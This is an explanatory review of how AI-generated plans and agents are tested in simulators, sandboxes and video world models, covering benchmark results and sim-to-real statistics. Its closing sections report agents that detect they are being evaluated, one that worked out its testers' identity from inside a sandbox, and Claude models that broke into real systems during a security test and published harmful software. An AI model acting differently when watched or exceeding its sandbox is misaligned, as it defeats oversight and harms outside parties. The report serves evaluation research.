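A larger test measures the ability to plan separately from the ability to avoid danger. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of each task. The basic version contains the goal, the starting situation and the rules for each action. The other also specifies when an action is dangerous. The language model plans with the basic version, and a validator then checks the plan against both.

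In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach. In a safe plan, the robot puts the knife in a drawer and closes the drawer. The model has information about the child, but it has to infer that leaving the knife on the table is dangerous.

The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 hard tasks. Gemini 3 Pro failed to write a workable plan for only 0.4% of them, but it wrote dangerous plans for about 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly a fifth of its workable plans were still dangerous. Every task contains a danger, so these figures don't measure how often a household robot would cause harm.

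The 18 models with public weights ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Depending on the model, they found a workable plan for 0.4% to 99.3% of tasks, and larger models generally did much better. But all 18 avoided the danger in between 38 and 57% of tasks, whether or not the plan worked. Larger models therefore wrote more plans that both worked and avoided the danger mainly because more of their plans worked. Three commercial reasoning models avoided the danger in 71 to 81% of tasks, but Zhang and colleagues could not tell which part of the models' training was responsible.

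Dangers to people's privacy and breaches of social norms were especially hard to avoid. For example, one plan had a delivery robot interrupt a church service. Longer plans can't explain this difficulty, because tasks with these risks needed fewer steps than tasks with physical dangers.

### Testing plans against hidden rules

*SIMMER* and the tests by Zhang and colleagues check for hazards that the model has to work out for itself. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow rules they have been told. The models read a plain-English description of each task, including what every action requires and changes. VAL then checks every action and the goal against a hidden PDDL model that states the same rules exactly.

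The 50 tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning internet traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in beds. Ten of the tasks are impossible. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. They chose these older models, which have no special training in long reasoning, because the prompting methods being tested were designed for such models.

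The models wrote complete plans with six prompting methods, including asking directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning, self-critique, and Tree of Thoughts, which has the model compare several partial plans. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning did best, solving 31 of the 40 possible tasks (77.5%), compared with 57.5% when it was asked directly. With so few tasks and so many comparisons, no improvement from a prompting method was statistically reliable. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as much text as asking directly and did worse with three of the four models.

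The same models also acted one step at a time, using ReAct or one of two extended versions of it, and the best result was only 40%. This is surprising because an agent can always read the whole task, write a complete plan and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent that does this would perform at least as well as a model that only writes plans, and they gave the agents enough steps to do it. But the agents usually acted without a complete plan, and they checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

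ReAct had almost no immediate failures in SIMMER, but about two-thirds of its attempts at the possible tasks ended with one here. Much of the difference is probably because SIMMER reports a rejected action and lets the agent continue, while here a rejected action ends the run. As with FF-Replan, a test that lets an agent continue after every mistake shows little about how the agent would handle actions it can't undo.

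Agents also have to recognise when no plan will work. In one impossible task, packages have to go to a city that has no truck. Across all models and methods, the systems recognised only 32 of 360 impossible cases, and more than half of the correct answers from complete plans came from a single task. They called a possible task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so they almost always produced a plan, whether or not the task was possible. VAL rejects any plan for an impossible task, but its report only shows what is wrong with that plan, so a reader may keep asking the model for a better one.

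Newer models would probably solve more of the possible tasks, because GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4.1 in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. It is less clear whether they would recognise impossible ones. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27% of impossible block-stacking tasks.

### Plans made from a picture

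A model that plans from a picture can also be wrong about where things are. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NSDL*, trained a small model to look at an image of a room and divide a task among several robots. The model lists the unmet goals and the main steps, and assigns a robot to each step. A conventional program, the solver, then adds some of the missing steps and schedules the robots' movements. The solver doesn't receive the image, so it relies on the model's description.

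The researchers replayed each finished plan from the true starting state and sorted the plans by outcome. An infeasible plan contains an action the simulator can't carry out. Other plans run to the end without reaching the goal, or reach it in more steps than a reference plan. The results below are for the version with seven billion parameters, before a final round of training.

| Result of replay | LOCUS (560 tasks) | VIKI-L2 (1,800 tasks) |
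|---|---|---|
| Correct | 289 | 1,764 |
| Infeasible | 109 | 30 |
| Goal not reached | 143 | 2 |
| Too long | 18 | 4 |
| Rejected before replay | 1 | 0 |

The model was right on 98% of VIKI-L2 tasks but only 52% of LOCUS tasks. One reason is that the 1,800 VIKI-L2 tasks resemble those used in training, while 380 of the 560 LOCUS tasks are deliberately harder. The model was right on 79% of the 180 LOCUS tasks that resemble the training tasks and 38% of the harder ones.

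The same method scored 97% on a separate set of 1,218 VIKI-L2 tasks of kinds that did not appear in training, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole difference. LOCUS also requires more judgement. The model may have to decide which of several objects are already in the right place, infer that a missing object is in a closed cabinet, or have a chain of robots pass an object along.

The solver's rules caught almost none of these failures. A check of the plans' structure rejected one of the 560 LOCUS plans, but 270 of the others failed in the replay. In 55 of the infeasible plans, a robot tried to take something out of a cabinet without opening it, and 24 involved an object that wasn't there. A plan like this can be consistent with the model's description of the room and still fail in the actual room.

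Most plans that missed the goal went wrong because the model failed to identify correctly what still needed doing. Of the 230 goals that needed work and that it got wrong, it had never listed 91%. Giving it the true positions of objects, in the format used in its training, raised its score by only three percentage points and hardly changed the number of goals it missed. The household robots that Muriki and colleagues tested also failed largely because they left out parts of the task.

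The plans in the "too long" row reached the goal. If extra steps do no harm, these plans should count as successes, which would raise the LOCUS score from 52% to 55%. The final round of training raised the original score to 56%.

### How much detail do these replays add?

SIMMER's executor is more detailed than the planning model, because it tracks contamination that the listed requirements don't mention. The validator used by Zhang and colleagues is also more detailed, but only about danger. Both can therefore reveal problems that a language model could not find by checking its plan against the rules it received.

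The validators used by Corrêa and colleagues and by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues check plans independently but add no detail, because they contain the same rules that the language model received. NSDL's replay uses nearly the same rules as its solver, but it adds the true starting state, which the model had to infer from an image.

None of these simulators computes forces, slipping objects or random delays. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from industrial control in which a plan sets a temperature that the rules allow but the cooling system can't reach because it is already at full power. A symbolic check would pass this plan, while a simulation of the cooling system would reveal the problem but take longer to run.

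### When the agent doesn't follow its plan

A replay tests the plan an agent wrote, which the agent may not follow. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied three models on household, web and programming tasks. Each model wrote a plan, then received that plan as guidance while acting with ReAct. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions between them.

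In three of the four benchmarks, the agents followed their plans in only 12 to 45% of runs, depending on the model. In the fourth, WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, they followed them in 42 to 68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household benchmark ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none that were longer.

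These percentages are rough because it is often hard to tell whether an action carries out a planned step. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program agreed with two human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other, but that agreement was only modest (about 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

An agent should sometimes leave its plan, for example when it finds the fridge empty. Oota and colleagues also tested software that controls the order of execution, such as by splitting a task into subgoals and handing them out one at a time. With this software, DeepSeek-V4 completed 84% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48% when it received its plan only as guidance. It completed 92% with software that ran several plans and chose the best result, although this gave it more attempts.

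Agents also depart from plans that people give them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. Agents that were regularly reminded of the plan followed it more closely and fixed more bugs. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so following a plan more closely helps only if the plan is good.

An open-loop replay is therefore informative only if the agent must then carry out the same steps. Perseverance's engineers could rely on this because they sent the rover a fixed list of waypoints. If an agent is free to change its plan, the engineer should replay the whole agent closed-loop and apply the failure checks to its actions rather than its original plan.

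## How well does a detailed simulator predict the real world?

A detailed simulator can identify the better of two plans and still be wrong about how often each will fail. It can also get the failure rate right while mispredicting many individual runs. Whether a simulator is good enough therefore depends on what the engineer is using it to decide. Most published comparisons between simulators and the real world test robot control policies, but the same measurements work for plans.

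### Where the gap comes from

Suppose a robot pushes a bottle across a table. The bottle slides ten centimetres in the simulator but only eight on the real table.

The friction in the simulator may be too low. The engineer can measure a few real pushes and raise the friction until the simulated distances match the real ones. If the same value works for gentle and hard pushes, only the parameter was wrong. If they need different values, the simulator probably leaves out a phenomenon, such as water sloshing in the bottle, and no friction value can make up for it.

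The simulator can also lack information about a particular site. A friction value from the laboratory will be wrong for a sticky kitchen table, and photographs from orbit showed the sand ripples on Mars poorly. The simulator may also have a fault, such as a bug that lets the bottle sink into the table.

If the friction is uncertain, the engineer can draw it at random in each replay, as EMPIRIC does, and see whether the plan still works. The sloshing water needs new code, and the sticky table needs a visit to the kitchen. Running the same plan in a second simulator can expose a bug. (An agent that notices a test and behaves differently can widen the gap too, but this mostly concerns agents that work through software.)

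### Plans that worked only in simulation

*SIMPACT* describes a robot arm that replays its plans in a simulator before it moves. Software reconstructs the objects on a table in three dimensions from one colour picture with depth measurements. An AI model estimates their mass, friction or stiffness and proposes ten sequences of actions. The system replays these in the simulator, and the model can use the results to revise its plan up to three times. The arm then carries out the final plan without using new observations to correct it.

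The simulator takes about two minutes to build and relies on guesswork, but replaying plans in it raised the real robot's success rate over seven tasks from 14% to 71% of runs.

The researchers also compared 100 runs in the simulator with the same runs on the robot, 20 for each of five tasks. Half used finished plans, and half used the model's first proposals so that the comparison would include more failures. The results matched in 89 cases. In the other 11, the plan succeeded in the simulator but failed on the robot. Seven of these failures came from two tasks that depend on delicate contact: tilting a box upright against another box and squeezing modelling clay into a square.

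No plan failed in the simulator and then worked on the robot. The optimizer's curse may partly explain this, because the system had searched for finished plans that did well in the simulator.

The 89% includes plans that failed both in the simulator and on the robot, which an engineer would never have used. The failure rate on the robot among plans that passed in the simulator is more useful. The finished plans succeeded on the robot in 35 of their 50 runs. Every plan that worked on the robot had also worked in the simulator, and another 11 runs succeeded only in the simulator, so at least 35 + 11 = 46 of the 100 runs succeeded in simulation. Those 11 runs are therefore between 11% and 24% of the simulated successes, and the low figure applies if nearly all the first proposals worked.

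*SIMPACT* cites several of the causes above. The guessed physical parameters can be wrong, and because the camera sees each object from only one side, the software has to guess the other. Open-loop execution then lets small errors add up. The researchers suggest estimating the parameters from the robot's real interactions with the objects. This should help with the clay but won't reveal the hidden side of a box.

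### Trials, rates and rankings

Engineers can measure the gap between a simulator and the real world by running paired trials, in which the simulator and the real robot start from the same conditions and follow the same plan. The simplest measure is the share of pairs with the same result, but it is hard to interpret if chance affects the outcome. Suppose a plan succeeds 80% of the time, and nothing about the starting conditions shows which runs will fail. Even a perfect simulator would match the real result in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. If the plan succeeded 98% of the time, the match rate would rise to 96%, although the simulator would be no better at predicting which runs will fail.

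A second measure is the difference between the simulated and real success rates. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a policy that puts toy kitchen items into a box. With partial credit, its average score was 0.820 in the simulator and 0.825 on the real robot. But the correlation between the paired scores was only 0.59, so the simulator was much better at predicting the average than the individual results.

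Engineers choosing between plans care most about whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the simulated and real rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It doesn't measure how much the ranking mistakes matter. Suppose three plans succeed in 80%, 75% and 40% of real runs. The rank correlation is 0.5 whether the simulator swaps the first two or the last two, even though only the first swap is nearly harmless.

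The mean maximum rank violation accounts for this. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real performance from any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these values across all policies. The first swap gives (5 + 5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 3.3 percentage points, and the second gives (0 + 35 + 35) ÷ 3 = 23.3.

A simulator can rank policies perfectly even if its estimates of their success rates are inaccurate. If it reports the wrong result in a random 10% of runs, policies that really succeed in 90%, 50% and 10% of runs will appear to succeed in 82%, 50% and 18%. The ranking is right, and the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real rates is exactly 1, because it measures only how close the points are to a straight line. Yet a plan that fails once in 100 runs would appear to fail in 10.8% of them, and one that fails once in 1,000 would appear to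 fail in 10.1%. An engineer would need tens of thousands of replays to tell these two plans apart.

Real simulators show the same pattern. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a robot's workspace in simulation, nearly all simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, but the policies that did better in simulation also did better in reality.

Rankings can also depend on the test conditions. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares the rankings of five policies in three simulators with their rankings on a real robot arm. The policies were tested on nine tabletop tasks with changes to the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. The table gives the rank correlation between each simulator and the real robot.

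| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Instructions | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real-robot ranking perfectly when the instructions changed, but was unrelated to it when the lighting or image quality changed. A new layout did the most harm in VLA-Arena, but unfamiliar objects did the most harm on the real robot, so an engineer who relied on VLA-Arena might have spent time on the wrong weakness. REALM correctly ordered all four kinds of change by how much harm they did.

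The real-world ranking is uncertain too. Each policy had about 45 real runs per kind of change, which leaves a standard error of up to 7.5 percentage points in its success rate. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compares policies after only 20 real trials each. At that sample size, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time will outscore one that succeeds 70% of the time in about a fifth of comparisons, so even a perfect simulator would often seem to have ranked them wrongly.

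### Video models as simulators

A physics simulation of a new scene takes a lot of work to set up, and liquids, soft objects and people are hard to simulate. Some researchers therefore use video models, which learn from recordings to predict what a camera will see next. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's video model Veo 2 to a robot with two arms. The model receives a first image from each of the robot's four cameras and the movements the policy has chosen, and generates a video of the result. The test is closed-loop because the policy chooses its next movements from that video.

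The team tested eight versions of a policy and compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the versions well but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. The robot in the videos also behaved dangerously. It touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. When the team then recreated both scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

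These episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge the videos. The model also made mistakes that a physics simulator wouldn't, such as making a new object appear while the gripper was touching another.

More recent video models have reached very high correlations with real success rates. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 for *RoboWorld* (2026), which tests eight policies. The model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached 0.983 for six policies, with 90 sessions each. In that open-loop test, the model received only the first image and the robot's sequence of actions. The actions probably came from the real sessions, so they may have revealed some of the results. For example, a robot that reaches for a cup a second time probably missed it the first time, but a plan written in advance contains no such clues.

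Individual runs are harder to predict than averages. The best model in *WorldLine* (2026) predicted 74% of individual runs correctly. Correlations elsewhere can still be high because random mistakes about single runs need not change the ranking of averages. *RoboWorld*'s correlation also rose with more trials. All three of these studies used another AI model to judge the videos, so some of the errors may be the judge's.

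A simulator can rank the best policies wrongly even when its results have a high overall correlation with the reference results. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares video models with an ordinary simulator, not with the real world. One video model's results had a correlation of 0.91 with the ordinary simulator's across eight policies. The three best policies succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of runs in the ordinary simulator, but the video model underestimated them by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points, so it ranked the best policy last of the three. *PrimeSim*'s own model ranked all eight correctly.

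*DreamTrue* (2026), which also uses an ordinary simulator as its reference, found the opposite error for weak policies. Its baseline video model often showed failed grasps as successful. This error matters more for a replay test because it hides the failures the test is meant to find.

How accurately a simulator ranks policies also depends on which policies are compared. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the video model. Wang and colleagues add that an evaluation is less useful when the evaluator is not independent of the system it tests. A video model trained on the same recordings as the policy could be unreliable in the same situations as the policy.

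### Correcting simulated runs with a few real ones

If the simulator's success rate is too high or too low, paired trials can correct it. The estimate is

simulated rate (many runs) + [real rate (pairs) − simulated rate (pairs)].

This is the control-variate formula for fast and slow simulators, with b set to 1 and the real world in place of the slow simulator. Badithela and colleagues base their SureSim method on the same idea, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference.

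Suppose a plan succeeds in 95% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further paired trials, it succeeds 47 times in the simulator (94%) and 42 times in reality (84%). The simulated success rate was ten percentage points too high in the paired trials, so the corrected estimate is 95% − 10% = 85%.

The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the simulated and real results disagree. Suppose they differ in seven trials, six where only the simulated run succeeded and one where only the real run did. The differences have a variance of 7/50 − 0.1² = 0.13, so the correction has a standard error of √(0.13 ÷ 50), or 5.1 percentage points. The 1,000 simulated runs add almost nothing to this error. The 50 real trials alone would have given an estimate of 84% with a standard error of 5.2 points. Either way, the 95% interval extends about ten points in each direction, so the simulator hardly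 improves the precision.

If the results had differed in only five trials, all in the same direction, the standard error would have been 4.3 points. Matching that without a simulator would take about 73 real trials. If they had differed in nine trials, seven in one direction and two in the other, the standard error would have been 5.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. Setting b below 1 can prevent this, but Badithela and colleagues warn that an existing control-variate method doesn't guarantee the stated confidence when there are few real trials. SureSim guarantees it if SureSim's assumptions hold.

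They tested SureSim on two policies. Each test used 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of extra simulated runs. One policy had learned only to pick up a tomato but had to handle other objects. The other was the toy-kitchen policy mentioned earlier, which they tested with objects starting in four positions or only in the three easiest.

| Test | Real score | Simulated score | Correlation | Real trials saved |
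|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | over 25% |
| Toy-kitchen policy, four positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Toy-kitchen policy, three positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | none |

In the last test the robot nearly always succeeded, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores. This is a problem for showing that a plan is 99% reliable, because real failures are so rare that the simulator can reduce the number of real trials needed only if it predicts almost exactly which runs fail.

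The method also assumes that the pairs and the extra simulated runs come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took most of the other objects from a library of digital models. In the test with four positions, the simulated score was 0.820 for the real objects and 0.772 for the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the robot scored 0.825 in the real world. The library objects may have been slightly harder, or the difference may be due to chance.

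A correction applies only to the plan or policy that the engineer used in the paired simulated and real runs. That suits a warehouse that will run the same plan every day, but an engineer deciding whether a Mars rover should drive a route once can't first test it with 50 real drives. The engineer would have to use a correction from earlier drives and hope that the simulator is wrong by the same amount on the new one.

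### Is more detail better?

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found that a detailed simulator can predict the real world less well than a simple one. They trained policies to guide four-legged robots through buildings in two kinds of simulation. The detailed kind calculated forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simple kind didn't simulate the legs, and once a second it moved the robot straight to where its commanded speed would take it.

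The policies then controlled a real Spot robot in an office lobby, with 15 runs per kind of training. Policies trained in the simple simulation reached the goal in every run. Those trained in two detailed simulators reached it in 40% and 67% of runs.

One reason is speed. The simple simulation gave a policy ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The other is that policies trained in a detailed simulator came to depend on its particular physics. One policy succeeded in 50% of runs in the simulator it was trained in, but in only 22% in the other detailed simulator. Spot's manufacturer also doesn't publish the robot's walking software, so no simulator could reproduce it, and the detailed simulators precisely modelled leg movements that differed from the real robot's.

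One reply is that training and testing need different levels of detail. A policy trained without slippery floors can still do well if the robot's walking software deals with slips, but a test without slippery floors can't reveal that a plan would fail because of them. Truong and colleagues' results support this reply. When they ran the policies in the detailed simulators, those trained in simpler simulators again did better. So although the detailed simulators were poor for training, tests in them favoured the same kind of policy as tests on the real robot.

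The detailed simulations were less good at predicting success rates. One policy type succeeded in 60% of simulated runs and 40% of real ones, while another succeeded in 20% and 67%. The simple simulation was closer, with 93% and 100%, but its success rates were easier to predict because its policies almost never failed, either in simulation or in reality. With 15 real runs each, all these figures are rough.

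*A Practical Recipe* also favours realistic simulators for testing. Replacing a banana with five other objects in one simulator changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking. The paper concludes that mismatched objects matter less than the simulator's overall realism. However, it compared only three simulators, which differ in many ways.

When an agent uses replays to improve its plan, the replays serve as training as well as testing. *SIMPACT*'s agent, for example, can come to depend on the simulator's errors the way a trained policy does, so more detail helps such an agent only if the detail is accurate.

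Simple measurements of a real robot can also help more than detailed physics. Truong and colleagues measured how much the Spot robot's actual speed differed from its commanded speed, then added random errors of that size to the simple simulation. Policies trained this way took more direct routes. The team recommends simple simulation for tasks with high-level actions, such as navigation, but says dexterous hand tasks still need accurate physics.

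### When detailed simulators disagree

Detail does not guarantee accuracy, since detailed simulators can give different results for the same test. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three driving simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two.

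They then searched for roads on which such software fails. When a search used one simulator, only 47% of the failures it found occurred in all three simulators. Their method, MultiSim, runs each road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which both give similar results. This raised the share to 70%. They treated a failure in all three simulators as a genuine defect, but didn't test this on a real car.

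Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) came closer to such a test in *Two is Better Than One*. They found that two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone, but they checked the predictions against a detailed digital copy of a small self-driving car rather than the physical car. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), which compares two commercial simulators on a pedestrian-detection system, also recommends using more than one simulator.

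Counting only the failures that simulators agree on removes false alarms, but it can also remove real failures. On a hot morning, the vaccine delivery plan would fail only in a simulator that tracks the vaccine's temperature, and the engineer would be wrong to dismiss that failure. When two simulators disagree, the engineer should therefore find out which difference between them caused the disagreement.

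A simulator may not even reproduce its own results. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails under identical conditions. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of their scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA were potentially flaky.

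Rerunning a simulation with the same random seed can still give a different result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other sources of variation in a simulated robot, including rounding in the calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, the processing of camera images and delays in messages between programs. If an engineer changes one event in a failed replay and it then passes, the change may not be the reason. The engineer can check for this by first rerunning the failed replay several times with nothing changed.

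Flaky verdicts also make high reliability hard to demonstrate. If a simulator wrongly reports a failure in 1% of runs, a plan that never fails has only a 5% chance of passing 299 replays in a row. Discarding all flaky tests is unsafe, because a test whose result flips between success and failure may involve the car passing a few centimetres from a wall.

### Doyle's catch

In 2016, the safety researcher David Woods called a related problem "Doyle's catch". Modern simulation and prototyping tools make it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything under ideal enough conditions. Real conditions are rarely that ideal, so a system that works in a demonstration may still lack the robustness it needs in use. Woods named the problem after the control engineer John Doyle, who had described the background with David Alderson in their 2010 paper *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications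 For Network-Centric Infrastructures*.

People who want a plan to pass can make the replay too easy. They can leave out the wind, start every object in its proper place or keep adjusting the simulator until the plan works. Each of these choices may have a good reason. Badithela and colleagues, for example, adjusted the simulated lighting until their policies did as well as possible, because a mismatch in lighting can make a policy fail in the simulator when it would work in reality. Without real trials for comparison, they could not have known whether this made the simulator too easy. Their paired trials showed that it had not, since the simulated scores were still slightly below the real ones.

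## What changes when the agent acts through software and people?

When an agent works by sending commands and messages, a realistic simulator has to model permissions, delays and other people's actions rather than friction or air drag. Its fidelity depends on how well it captures what the agent is allowed to do, how long commands take, what happens when a command only partly works, what others change in the meantime, and how people respond.

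Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent plans to copy the records, check that both databases hold the same number of records, switch the website to the new database and delete the old one. In its planning model, every command either works or fails, and the records don't change while the agent copies them.

But the shop stays open, and during the hour of copying, 600 customers change their addresses in the old database. If the agent copies at a steady pace and the changes come at random, about half of them affect records it has already copied. The new database then has outdated addresses for about 300 customers. The plan's check can't detect this latent failure because the number of records still matches, so the agent deletes the old database and the correct addresses with it.

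Commands can also fail partway. Suppose the agent sends the records in 100 batches, and the connection drops just after the new database has stored one batch. The agent gets no confirmation, so it can't tell whether the batch arrived. If it sends the batch again, some customers may appear twice. If each batch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of this happening, about one migration in ten would be affected.

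A plan usually stops with an error if the agent lacks a permission it needs, but extra permissions can let a mistake go through. If the agent's account can also delete the shop's backups, a wrong name in the last command may destroy them without warning.

People are harder to represent. The agent might ask the manager whether it may delete "the old copy", and the manager might agree, thinking of last month's backup. Or the manager might understand the question and agree on Monday, then learn on Tuesday that the accountants need the old database until the end of the year. An agent that treats Monday's answer as permanent will still delete the database on Wednesday.

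### Three ways to rehearse the migration

In the simplest replay, a language model reads each command and writes a plausible reply, with no database behind it. This can reveal that the plan deletes the old database before checking the new one, or never has the agent ask the manager. But the model might write "100,000 records copied" in reply to a command that the real software would reject. It also doesn't keep track of 100,000 records, so the lost addresses will appear only if it happens to include them in a reply.

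A sandbox is an isolated computer that can run the real database software, for example with 1,000 invented customers. The software itself determines whether each command works, and the engineer can cut the connection to see whether customers appear twice. But invented data tends to be tidy. If the new database rejects names longer than 50 characters, the test reveals this only if one of the invented names is that long.

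The sandbox's small size also hides the lost addresses. Copying 1,000 records at the same pace takes 36 seconds, and 1,000 customers make only about six changes an hour. The expected number of lost addresses is therefore 0.03 instead of 300, so about 97% of sandbox tests would lose none. A database with a hundredth of the customers loses, on average, a ten-thousandth as many addresses, because the number of changes per hour and the copying time both fall by a factor of 100.

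A staging copy is a near duplicate of the working system, with the same software, settings and accounts, and often a copy of the real data. It can reveal the long names, the missing permissions and that copying takes three hours instead of one. But no customers use it, so no addresses change and the faulty plan still passes. The engineer can fix this by playing back a recorded hour of customer activity during the migration. As with a rover's old logs, the weakness is that recorded customers don't react. Real customers may click twice or give up if the copying slows down the website.

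The staging copy makes the software more realistic, but not the people. It has no manager who changes their mind, whereas the text-only simulation can include one. An engineer can combine the two by having a language model play the manager while the agent works on the staging copy.

### How realistic are simulated tools and people?

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early test of text-only simulation, in their 2023 paper *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. GPT-4 simulated 36 sets of tools in 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would be valid failures in the real world and the rest were false alarms. The researchers also reproduced six of the seven severe failures they tried on a real command line. That took eight hours, compared with less than 15 minutes in the simulation. Both checks covered only failures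 that ToolEmu had found, so they don't show how many it missed.

Simulated users have a similar problem. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using tasks in which an AI agent serves a shop's customers. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Success rates with simulated customers were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct them.

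Agents also have trouble when their tools and surroundings change. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) argue in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* that most tests assume stable rules, reliable tools and one clear goal. They built a grid game that breaks these assumptions. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only nearby squares, and sometimes sees them wrongly. Looking further uses energy, hazards spread, and the agent's actions can become less reliable partway through, much as a software update can change how a tool behaves.

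On the largest grid, four of the five language models won between 26 and 38% of their 50 games, and the fifth won none. With so few games, the order of the best four could easily be due to chance. Some losses may also have been bad luck, because the map has only two fragments by default and the agent has to get the third from squares with random contents.

The stronger models made most of their observations in the first few steps, although the game kept changing. An agent that checks the manager's permission only at the start of a migration has the same weakness. The game differs too much from office software for its success rates to apply to a database plan, but its disturbances would be easy to add to a sandbox.

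### Replaying the agent instead of its plan

A fixed list of commands stays the same whether or not the database is real, but an agent that chooses its commands during the replay may conclude from its surroundings that it is in a test. The test will then understate the risk if the agent becomes more careful, or overstate it if the agent treats a simulation as permission to do things it would otherwise avoid.

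Noticing a test is therefore different from acting on that knowledge, so researchers have to measure the two separately. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured noticing by asking models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

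Agents can also look for clues themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox in April 2026. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures.

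None of this shows how much the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose an agent mentions being tested in 60% of replays, and does something harmful in 5% of those and 25% of the rest. Its overall rate of harm is 13%, but in real use, where nothing suggests a test, it could be closer to 25%. It could also be lower, because the replays in which the agent didn't mention a test may have been harder. To find out, researchers have to add or remove signs of a test at random and compare what the agent does.

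For some jobs, the engineer can avoid the problem by having the agent work on the staging copy while a program records its commands. The engineer can then check the commands and run that exact list on the real database. The agent's beliefs no longer matter during the real run, but the agent also can't respond if something unexpected happens.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional organisation's network. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic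 believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to inspect it.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 usually called its surroundings simulated. To check whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as such during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but had discounted it. Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim that the models acted as they did because they believed they were in a simulation.

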